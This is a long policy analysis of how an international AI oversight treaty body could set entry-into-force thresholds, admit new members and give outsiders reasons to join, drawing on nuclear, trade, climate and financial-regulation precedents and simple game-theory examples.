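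Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty in July 2026 (Persico, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, 2026). The treaty is not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states it requires. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. In the toy model, 44 states that are each 95% likely to accept have only a 10% chance of all accepting, and several of the treaty's 44 were never close to 95%.

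Each named state can also tie its ratification to another dispute. Egypt says that calling for entry into force is unviable without also addressing the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, quoted a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did. So at least two of the nine, Russia and China, may be waiting for the United States.

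The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so none of the five could block it alone. If each of them had been 70% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance of all five ratifying would have been 17%, but the chance of at least three ratifying would have been 84%. The rule did not guarantee that a superpower would join, though, because Britain, France and Canada would have been enough to meet the requirement for three.

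Founders can also require ratification by states that have particular facilities. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from states that each had a reactor that had reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by five states that each host a data centre above a certain size. This would ensure that inspectors had data centres to inspect, but it wouldn't guarantee that either leading AI power would join.

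| Treaty | Condition | From adoption or signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | 18 states, including three of five named | 9 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world emissions | 11 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 40 states | 15 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 22 states, including 17 with reactors | 2 years and 4 months |
| Rome Statute | 60 states | 4 years |
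| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, and 55% of industrialised countries' emissions | 7 years and 2 months |
| Test ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

### What each threshold would mean for AI

A share rule for AI would probably use computing power, which is easier to count than dangerous models. But estimates of China's share vary by a factor of three. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Pilz and colleagues counted large clusters by location and found that China had about 15%.

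Smuggling makes the count even harder. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled through 2025 made up about a third of China's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because information about the clusters is limited.

On the customs estimate, a threshold of 55% would give a veto to the United States but not to China. All the other countries together would reach only 28%, while the United States could meet the threshold alone. To give China a veto, the founders would have to set the threshold above 90%, or above 95% if they counted by ownership. Naming the two countries would be simpler and more honest.

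| Condition, on top of 15 ratifications | United States needed? | China needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Members host 55% of AI computing power | Yes | No |
| Members host 95% | Yes | Yes, on the customs estimate |
| Both leading AI powers ratify | Yes | Yes |
| At least one of them ratifies | Only if China refuses | Only if the United States refuses |
| Members host half the computing power outside the two | No | No |

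The last condition borrows from Kyoto, which measured its 55% threshold only among industrialised countries, a group that excluded China. By the customs estimate, it would require members with about 9% of the world's computing power, enough to prevent the body from starting work without any members that have large data centres. If the founders use any share rule, they should attach a table of agreed national shares to the treaty, because governments that dislike the treaty could otherwise dispute the figures for years.

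The body would be much more likely to start work if it required only one of the two leading powers to join. If each had a 30% chance of joining, an illustrative figure, the chance of getting at least one would be 51%, compared with 9% for both. But the other power might see the body as its rival's instrument.

Some duties do need both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. It argues that no such agreement is viable without both countries, and makes them the first two members of the treaty's executive council. This is right for a ban that strict, since neither country is likely to stop training while the other continues.

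But a treaty can set different thresholds for different provisions. Common standards and testing could start after 15 ratifications, while a limit on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined. The treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone used a similar arrangement. It set conditions for taking effect, including ratification by every state in the region, but let any state waive them for itself. It took effect in 1969 among the states that had waived them, and Cuba, the last to ratify, joined in 2002.

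### Work before entry into force

An organisation can start preparing before its treaty is in force. The IAEA's statute created a preparatory commission of 18 governments on the first day of signature. The commission could hire staff, draft a budget and borrow money from the United Nations, and it had nine months to prepare before the statute took effect. Seventy states signed on the first day, 26 October 1956, according to Hansard (1957), but the United Nations Treaty Series shows that the United States, Britain, Canada and France ratified only on 29 July 1957, the day the statute took effect.

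The test ban treaty is not in force, but its preparatory commission has built a working detection system. In 30 years, it has brought into service more than 90% of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring facilities, according to Kommersant. Fewer than 12 nuclear tests have taken place in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. The treaty isn't responsible for the whole decline, because the Soviet Union and the United States carried out their last tests in 1990 and 1992, before the treaty was written.

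It can't send inspectors to a suspicious site, because states have not yet accepted a duty to admit them. An AI commission could recruit examiners, test downloadable models and map large data centres from satellite images and power lines, but it would likewise need permission to go inside them.

A treaty should also have another way to enter into force if the threshold proves too high. Reaching Critical Will's *CTBT Article XIV Conferences* describes the regular conferences that states that support the test ban have held since 1999 to speed up ratification, but these conferences cannot waive the condition. The 2025 conference concluded that the prospect of entry into force "remains uncertain", the CTBTO reported. An AI treaty could provide that, if the threshold is still unmet after three years, the states that have ratified can bring it into force among themselves by a two-thirds vote.

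### Open accession

Under open accession, any state can join by depositing its acceptance of the existing rules and waiting a short time, which is 90 days under the Kyoto Protocol. About 50 of the protocol's 192 parties joined after it took effect. Australia had refused for years, but it ratified on 12 December 2007, nine days after a new government took office, without having to bargain with anyone first. An AI body would benefit from this speed, because a reluctant government might become willing to join after a frightening accident, and that willingness might last only a few months.

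The drawback is that existing members can't turn away a state they distrust. Syria's membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows both the benefit and the drawback of open admission. Syria joined in the autumn of 2013, under threat of American air strikes. It was a full member within a month, and inspectors arrived even sooner. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and other countries helped to remove and destroy them. Inspectors later found that the declaration was incomplete, and investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The members suspended Syria's vote in 2021.

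Verification does the most good in countries that others don't trust, which is a strong argument for easy entry. Syria broke its promises, but a body that admitted only trustworthy states would have rejected it and left its 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons in place.

### A founders' window

States could join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that China launched, as founders only if they signed its agreement by the end of 2015. The bank could start once at least ten signatories, together holding half the initial capital, had ratified the agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* lists 57 states that signed in time. The agreement took effect on 25 December 2015 for the 17 that had ratified it by then.

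Later applicants must already belong to the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. They need the support of a majority of the bank's governors, who must together hold a majority of the votes. They must then complete their own ratification and pay for their shares. Between May 2017 and December 2025, 48 states joined in this way. Ethiopia took about two months from approval to membership, and Armenia more than eight years.

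A deadline for founding membership gives states a reason to join early. Founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) each get 600 extra votes, and states that wanted to help finish the agreement had to apply by the end of March 2015. Britain applied that month despite American objections, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Canada waited until 2018 to join, and the United States and Japan have stayed out.

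The window also let signatories delay ratification for years and still keep their places as founders. South Africa signed in December 2015 and ratified almost eight years later, and Kuwait took nine and a half years. This is a minor nuisance for a bank, but in an AI body a government could reserve a founder's privileges while its developers went on working without inspection. The founders should therefore make those privileges lapse if a signatory hasn't ratified within, say, two years.

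The IAEA had a shorter window of 90 days. A state that applies later needs a recommendation from the board and approval from the general conference. Both bodies decide by majority and have to judge whether the state is "able and willing" to carry out its obligations. This lets members examine an applicant without giving any of them a veto.

### Negotiated entry

An applicant to the WTO has to negotiate the terms on which it joins. It first describes its trade policies to a working party, which any member can join. It then negotiates tariffs separately with each member that asks, and every concession applies to all members. The working party combines the results into a report and a protocol of accession. The treaty allows approval by two thirds of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus. The applicant then ratifies the terms and becomes a member 30 days later.

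The 128 members of the earlier trade agreement became WTO members, and 38 more had joined by August 2024. Kyrgyzstan's application took less than three years. China's took 15, counting from its application to the earlier agreement, and Russia's took 19. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, held up the Russian application until the two agreed in 2011 on how to monitor trade across their disputed borders.

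Entry to the European Union is even more demanding. An applicant has to be a stable democracy with a working market economy and adopt the whole body of EU law, which negotiators divide into 35 chapters. Every member has to agree before each chapter opens and before it closes, and then ratify the final treaty. Twenty-two states have joined the six founders since 1973, most recently Croatia in 2013. Finland joined less than three years after it applied, while Türkiye applied in 1987 and is still not a member.

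This process can change a country profoundly, because the applicant makes reforms before it joins. It also lets a single member hold up an applicant for its own purposes. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005, but Greece blocked talks from opening because it objected to the country's name. The country changed its name in 2019. France then held up the talks because it wanted to reform the entry process, and Bulgaria later held them up over a dispute about history and language.

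Members can make the opposite mistake and relax their standards to get a country in. States adopting the euro were supposed to have public debt below 60% of national output, or falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. Belgium and Italy joined at the start in 1999 with debts above 100%. Greece joined in 2001 using deficit figures that it later had to correct, and the corrected figures showed that it had exceeded the deficit limit. Members of an AI body might be similarly tempted to exempt a big country's military data centres, or to accept the country's own list of sites without checking it.

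### Admission by consensus

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates its members' controls on nuclear exports. Seven countries founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and it now has 48 members. The group considers whether an applicant can supply nuclear goods, enforces export controls, and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. An applicant can join only if all existing members agree.

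India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016 with American support. At a meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never signed, and some other governments also had doubts. India is still not a member. Pakistan applied days after India, and if India had been admitted first, it could have blocked Pakistan's admission indefinitely.

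The group had already given India much of what it wanted. In 2008 the members exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections, in return for promises that included opening more of its civil reactors to the IAEA. The exemption got inspectors into more Indian plants, but it gave India less reason to accept the stricter terms of membership.

| | At the start | Later entrants | Time to join | Who can block entry |
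|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 141 parties | About 50 | 90 days after deposit | Nobody |
| AIIB | 57 signatories | 48 | Two months to eight years after approval | A majority |
| WTO | 128 members | 38 | About 3 to 20 years | In practice, any member |
| European Union | 6 members | 22 | Under 3 years to more than 39 | Any member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 members | 41 | No fixed period | Any member |

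### Observers, associates and transition periods

An observer can attend meetings and usually speak, but cannot vote and has few duties. The WTO expects most observer governments to start negotiating for membership within five years. An AI body could gain a lot from American and Chinese observers even if neither country joined, but it should not show them unpublished test questions.

An associate takes on some duties of membership in return for some of its benefits. CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets future members spend a few years as associates. They pay a reduced contribution and work on its experiments but have no vote. Israel became an associate in 2011 and a full member in 2014. In an AI body, an associate could open its largest data centres to inspectors and receive the body's warnings about dangerous models.

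Associate status can also become permanent. Türkiye has had an association agreement with the EU's institutions since 1963. Norway follows most of the rules of the EU's single market without a vote on them, because its voters rejected membership. Permanent associate status might suit a great power that accepts inspection but doesn't want to look like a junior member. The draft treaty against superintelligence suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan, modeled on the island's nuclear inspections. The draft also lets the executive council invite other parties into its debates and show them sensitive information, but only council members make decisions.

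A transition period gives a full member extra time to meet some of its duties. After the EU admitted ten states in 2004, older members could restrict workers from eight of them for up to seven years. Seven years would be far too long for frontier AI. The draft treaty starts with the largest clusters of chips, measured by the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 processors:

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | Target for registration |
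|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 | Year 2 |

By the draft's estimate, a cluster of 10,000 could reach the training limit in a little over a day, while one of 16 would need about two years. A similar schedule would work for countries that join later, although Day 1 is realistic only if they declare their large sites before joining.

North Korea shows what can happen when a state joins a treaty before inspections begin. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and should have had an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but didn't have one until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

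### Promises dropped after entry

Applicants have the strongest reason to keep their promises before they are admitted. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to seek membership of a separate agreement on government purchasing as soon as possible, but it was still negotiating more than 20 years later. Hungary met the EU's democratic standards when it joined in 2004, but Viktor Orbán's governments later weakened the courts and the independent media. The EU can suspend a member's vote only if all the other members first agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from such a finding.

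The IAEA's rules are more workable. Its general conference can suspend, by a two-thirds vote on the board's recommendation, a member that persistently breaks the rules. A member also loses its vote automatically if it falls two years behind with its contributions. An AI body could automatically take away the vote of a state that refuses an inspection, so that no government would have to lead a campaign against it.

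A member can also leave when the rules become a burden. The test ban treaty would let a state withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The draft AI treaty would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This would remove most of the benefit of leaving, but few governments would agree to such a clause, and a state leaving to build a dangerous model would probably ignore it.

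### Rules for a body that has to inspect

A veto over new members makes sense in a joint AI project, where an untrustworthy entrant could steal the technology. In a body that only inspects, a new member opens itself to inspection, so a veto would give existing members little protection and might keep out the country they most need to check. If the United States were a founder with a veto, China's entry would depend on US politics at the time, and the reverse would be true if China were a founder.

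Long negotiations are also a poor fit for an AI oversight body, because AI models would go through many generations during a 15-year negotiation. They make sense at the WTO, where members want different concessions from each applicant, but AI inspectors need much the same access everywhere.

Open accession suits inspection best, provided the applicant accepts the inspectors before it gets a vote. A government would apply by declaring its frontier developers and large data centres. It would become an associate at once, and inspectors would have perhaps six months to compare the declaration with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images. This check would keep the applicant from getting a vote by hiding half its chips. The inspectors would then report whether they had seen everything they asked to see. Full membership would follow unless two thirds of the members voted against it, so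 a single rival could not block the applicant. If the applicant delayed the inspectors until they ran out of time, it would remain an associate.

The body could start work once about 15 states had ratified its treaty, provided that several of them hosted large data centres. Until then, a preparatory commission would hire examiners. Duties that could cause a country to lose its lead would take effect only when both leading AI powers had joined. This would let the body start without those two powers, but its founders would not know whether or when those duties would apply.

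## What gives outsiders a reason to join

Fair admission rules achieve little if governments don't want to apply. A state that joins an AI oversight body has to accept inspectors, limits on its companies and a share of the body's expenses, while outsiders can benefit from the body's work without accepting any of these. The founders therefore have to offer something outsiders can't get any other way, or put states that stay out at a disadvantage.

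### Free-riding and the stability test

The economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied the same problem in environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He started from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so the members themselves must want to keep it. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a later paper that builds on this work, defines an agreement as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming that every other state sticks to its own decision. When many countries shared the resource, treaties in both of Barrett's mathematical models did little to improve on what states would have done anyway.

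William Nordhaus, another economist, called this the "small-coalition paradox" in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* (Issues in Science and Technology). Two countries that agree to cut pollution can both gain, and each knows that the deal ends if it cheats. As more countries join, each has to make deeper cuts, because its cuts now benefit more partners. A country can then save a lot of money by leaving while the others keep cutting. Stable groups therefore tend either to have few members or to require only small cuts.

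### A worked example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states could join an AI body. A state gives up 4 units of benefit to join, and each member's restraint gives every state, including that member, 1 unit.

If all ten states join, each gains 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. But a state that leaves keeps the 4 and loses only the 1 it gained from its own restraint, so it ends up with 9. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 3 if it stays out. So no state joins and each gets 0, although all ten would prefer 6.

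Suppose members also receive a club benefit, an advantage they can withhold from outsiders, and that its value to each member is half the number of members. Access to members' markets works roughly like this, because a larger group has more customers.

| Members | Club benefit to each | What a member gets | What it would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
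| 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

A group of fewer than six states collapses, because each departure reduces the benefit for those who remain. At six, the members break even, and if they stay, a seventh state gains 0.5 by joining. An eighth gains 1, and the group grows to include all ten states.

A penalty of 1 on each outsider lowers this tipping point to four members. With the penalty, joining leaves a state only 2 worse off than staying out, before counting the club benefit, and four members are enough to make that benefit worth 2.

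The result depends on the kind of benefit. Suppose the members share a fixed stock worth 20 in total instead of market access, and there is no penalty. With six members, each gets 3.3, which is more than the 3 it loses by joining. With seven, each would get about 2.9, which is less than it loses, so the group stops at six. Founders who want a global body should look for benefits whose value to each member grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as others join.

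### The Montreal Protocol's threat and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had both a penalty and a club benefit. It banned trade between members and non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and in products containing them. A country that stayed out would have lost foreign suppliers and customers. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, noted that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Governments believed the threat because carrying it out would have helped the members by stopping non-members from taking over the production that members had given up.

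In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol set up a fund through which rich members would cover poorer members' costs of complying. Rich members had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries also got looser limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at first, but had to reach the same end point. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for financial help. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol.

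Countries faced the threat and the offer of money at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The problem was also unusually easy to solve. Ozone loss harms every country, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made them were the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. By contrast, an AI developer that gives up a dangerous training run has no obvious substitute to sell.

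The negotiators had also planned to ban products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. The members dropped the plan after experts concluded that it was impractical. Customs officers can detect the gas in a refrigerator, but not on a circuit board that a factory cleaned with it, because no trace remains. Most goods made with the help of AI also carry no trace of it, which is a serious problem for the trade bans discussed below.

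### The Financial Action Task Force and its blacklist

A small body can also change outsiders' behaviour without admitting them. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It started without a founding treaty and with 16 members, including the governments that regulate New York, London and Tokyo. It now has about 40 members. Most other states belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

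Reviewers check whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities apply them. The task force puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey" list, and the worst on a "black" one. It can't fine anyone, but banks read the lists and treat customers from listed countries as riskier. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including Russia. Russia passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and became a member in 2003. (The task force suspended it in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine.)

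Most research on the lists finds that listing affects countries. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in 2016 using records of payments between banks, with listed countries receiving up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sending as many as before.

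The lists' effect on crime is less clear. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reported that 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but that trends in money laundering itself are very hard to measure. A country can pass a law to get off a list and then rarely enforce it. North Korea and Iran have been on the blacklist for most of the past 15 years, so the threat evidently has little effect on governments already cut off from foreign banks.

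An AI body could publish a similar list of countries that don't supervise their developers. Insurers, investors and cloud companies might then avoid those countries without a government ordering them to. But the task force's lists matter because almost every bank needs access to the financial centres that its founders regulate. Twenty middle powers control nothing comparable in AI. Their list might worry a small country that wants foreign investment and have no effect on the United States.

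### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each keep the price of emitting carbon above an agreed minimum and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015) with a model of the world economy that had 15 countries and regions, using four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

The tariff can make joining the better choice for a government. Suppose the carbon price is $25 per ton and the other high-income countries have joined. With no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside, because it benefits from the others' cuts without paying for its own. With a 4% tariff, it loses $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion if it joins and charges the tariff to those still outside. Overall, it is then $44.1 billion a year better off as a member.

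| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable group |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable group |

With a target carbon price of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff doesn't persuade every country to join. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing a given tariff doesn't, so above some price most countries prefer to pay the tariff. The club then has few members, which makes its tariff hurt outsiders even less. At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower with a target of $100 than with a target of $50. An AI body that relied on penalties would run into the same limit. A modest penalty might persuade a state to accept common tests, but probably not to stop its companies from training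 frontier models.

The model favors the club by assuming that governments have changed trade law to allow the tariff and that outsiders don't retaliate. Members also have a reason to impose a small tariff, because it pushes down the price of imports and makes them slightly richer, whereas refusing to buy a useful AI system would make them poorer.

The results also offer little evidence about how a club would grow from a small start. To find a stable group, the model lets any set of countries change sides together if all of them would gain. In the ten-state example, all ten states could therefore join at once, without first reaching the tipping point. Real governments would probably have to join a few at a time. Nordhaus did not claim to know whether such a club would begin with a world conference or with a few countries that then invited others.

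### The club the G7 actually created

The G7 set up a Climate Club without the tariff. Its *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) committed members to compare the effects of their policies and hold a "strategic dialogue" on the risk that industry moves to countries with weaker rules. According to the International Energy Agency, 36 countries launched the club on 1 December 2023 as an open and inclusive forum. WAM's *COP31* (2026) reported that it had 53 members by November 2026.

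The club has grown by almost half in three years, but it asks little of its members. Its September 2025 "voluntary principles" recognise each country's right to set its own climate policy, according to Argus Media's *Climate Club initiative launches 'voluntary principles'* (2025). In 2027 members will try to agree on which steel and cement products count as near-zero emission, and will consider a common target for those products' market share, as SteelOrbis' *COP31* reported. That would be useful, but it is far from a minimum carbon price backed by a tariff. Nordhaus's model suggests that no country would accept such a price without the tariff. The G7's club has not tested this, because it has never asked its members for such a price.

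### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues worked out how a trade penalty could support AI oversight. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for national regulators, which might include licensing frontier training runs and large data centres. The organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that they had suitable laws and enforced them.

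Certified countries would outlaw imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. These restrictions would give governments a reason to seek certification, and that reason would get stronger as more markets adopted them.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but does not impose penalties. If the American regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States, so airlines that want to fly there need a competent regulator at home. China and the European Union have related rules.

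The most original part of the proposal is an optional rule that a country must impose the trade restrictions itself to be certified. Normally, each government must choose to punish a rule-breaker, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this rule, punishment is the default, and a government that spares a friend risks losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues warned that if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the system could fall back to voluntary enforcement or collapse.

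National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies, which would make it harder for foreign inspectors to steal secrets but would also weaken verification. When Hans Blix ran the International Atomic Energy Agency, he compared self-inspection in the nuclear field to a sign in a lift saying that the owner had inspected it, which would not be very reassuring. A certificate for the United States would show that American regulators had the right powers, but other governments would still have to trust them to use those powers on American companies.

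The import ban would be hard to enforce. An aircraft has to physically enter a country, but a company in a certified country can use a model from an uncertified one over the internet to design a car, and nothing in the finished car reveals it. Someone could also copy such a model, rename it and run it on servers in a certified country. A narrower ban on selling the models themselves, or access to them, would be easier to police because large customers keep contracts and invoices. It would not cover goods made with AI, but the Montreal Protocol's trade ban also leaves out goods that are made with the chemicals it controls but do not contain them.

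Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to agree on the structure within six months, but suggested a smaller group start in parallel. The smaller group would put pressure on the wider talks, because governments would know others could go ahead without them. They warned that a club of aligned countries might have less legitimacy with other countries.

Later proposals have relied more on restricting supply than on banning imports. Belfield's chip agreement and Altman's forum would both withhold technology from countries that don't follow the rules, but neither exists yet. The closest measure in force is the EU's power to restrict sales of AI models, but it applies to individual companies whether or not their home country has joined an international oversight body.

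### Chips

Chips are probably the easiest of the possible benefits to withhold. Belfield pointed out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies each, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Developers also need new chips every few years, so a country that lost access would fall behind gradually even if it kept the chips it had.

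But chips are scarce, so they are like the fixed stock in the ten-state example. Members whose own companies are waiting for deliveries may not want more countries in the queue. Chips also differ from the Montreal Protocol's money, which paid countries to stop using something harmful. A shipment of advanced chips gives a new member the means to train dangerous models and gives inspectors more data centres to watch. Nuclear assistance went wrong in this way when India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

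An offer to China would have to include chips that the United States now refuses to sell it. Trager and colleagues expected certification to be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. If the United States kept its controls after China had accepted inspection, China would have received nothing for joining. To be credible, the offer would have to specify in advance which chips China could buy and how soon after the first successful inspection. Such a promise looks unlikely, with the United States still tightening its controls in November 2026.

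The value of chips as an inducement also depends on frontier models still needing huge numbers of them. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms or ways of spreading a training run across many small sites would weaken the whole approach.

### Models and safety research

Most governments could use a frontier model much sooner than they could build a data centre, so access to models should appeal to more of them. Members could, for instance, get new models a few weeks early and use them to find weaknesses in the software their hospitals and banks use before criminals do. Developers can also cut off a country's access quickly.

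Access to the best closed models gives outsiders a reason to join only to the extent that those models are better than the ones anyone can download. The founders must also have models to share, and middle powers would depend on American companies for them. Some countries may hesitate to join a club whose main benefit the US government could withdraw in an unrelated dispute.

Withholding safety research is a poor way to recruit non-members because it would put members at risk too. If members discover how to stop a model from deceiving its developers, they will want every developer to use the method, especially careless ones outside the body. They could hardly keep up a threat to withhold it for long.

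The body could instead offer services that cost money to provide. Trager and colleagues suggested that it monitor companies for any country that asked, so that small states wouldn't have to pay to build their own agency. The aviation agency offers similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. An AI body could send a team to a member whose hospitals were under attack by an escaped model. It would also give outsiders a basic warning, since the attack could spread, but it would send the team to members first.

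Services like these might well persuade Kenya or Moldova to join, but they would matter little to the United States or China, which can afford their own examiners and emergency teams.

### Trade law

WTO rules generally require a country to treat all other members' goods equally, so a ban on AI products from certain countries would need an exception. Trager and colleagues thought that the exceptions for safety and national security would probably cover their scheme, although they noted that lawyers still debate whether trade law applies to AI at all. A panel could ask four questions:

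- How important is the interest that the ban protects?
- How much does the ban contribute to protecting it?
- How severely does it restrict trade?
- Could a less restrictive measure reasonably do the same job?

The second and fourth look hardest for a ban that companies can evade over the internet.

The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, and the WTO's judges objected to its insistence on one particular method of protection. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) concludes from this that a climate club must admit goods from countries that reach the same goal by other means. According to the paper, its proposal raises unsettled legal questions, but a WTO panel would probably uphold it.

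An AI body that followed this advice would accept models from a non-member that supervised its developers as strictly as members do. That would weaken the pressure to join, but members would lose little, because a country with equally strict rules isn't free-riding. Members would still need to check the country's claims, so it would have to admit inspectors whether or not it joined.

WTO rules may matter less than they seem to. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses a case can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. This makes it easier both for a club to impose penalties and for outsiders to retaliate.

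### Retaliation and the leading AI powers

According to Barrett (2008), trade penalties have to be severe to change a government's mind, but the more severe they are, the less other governments believe anyone will impose them. If the target also thinks the rules are unfair, it may retaliate and start a trade war.

The ten-state example has so far assumed that penalties do not hurt the members that impose them. Suppose instead that each member loses 0.25 for every outsider it penalises, through retaliation or because it goes without useful products. The tipping point then rises from four back to six, where it was with no penalty. A coalition also has the most outsiders to penalise when it is founded, and the fewest members to share the strain. It would be wiser to begin with benefits and leave penalties until most large markets have joined.

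Trade threats have worked against the United States before. It imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on carefully chosen goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. However, the EU had a legal ruling behind it, and Bush gave up only some protection for one industry, which is far less than a president would give up by opening America's leading AI laboratories to foreign inspectors.

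For example, suppose that one of the ten states would lose 12 rather than 4 by joining, because it has a leading AI industry to restrain. Its own restraint is still worth only 1 to it, so it needs another 11 to make joining worthwhile. With the other nine inside, it would get a club benefit of 5 and avoid a penalty of 1, a total of only 6, so it stays out. The other nine have no reason to leave, so the group is stable but lacks the member that matters most. The penalty would have to be six times as large to change this, and a country that powerful could do a lot of damage in return.

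The leading powers might respond better to an offer of mutual restraint, which only they can make each other. The United States and China would presumably each value a reliable check on the other's laboratories. Suppose that two of the ten states face the cost of 12, and that each would gain 10 from the other's restraint. If their duties apply only once both have joined, neither can get that 10 without joining. Adding the 5, the 1 from avoiding the penalty and the 1 from its own restraint brings each state's gain to 17, which is more than 12, so each has a reason to join if the other does.

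Europe's experience with conditional offers on climate is discouraging. According to Barrett, the European Community proposed a carbon tax in 1992 on condition that other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the plan. Before the Kyoto conference, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, and ended up agreeing to 8%. The other governments evidently didn't value Europe's restraint enough to match it. A conditional AI treaty would fail for the same reason if the United States or China cared more about staying ahead than about what the other might build.

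## How AI bodies that began with few members have grown

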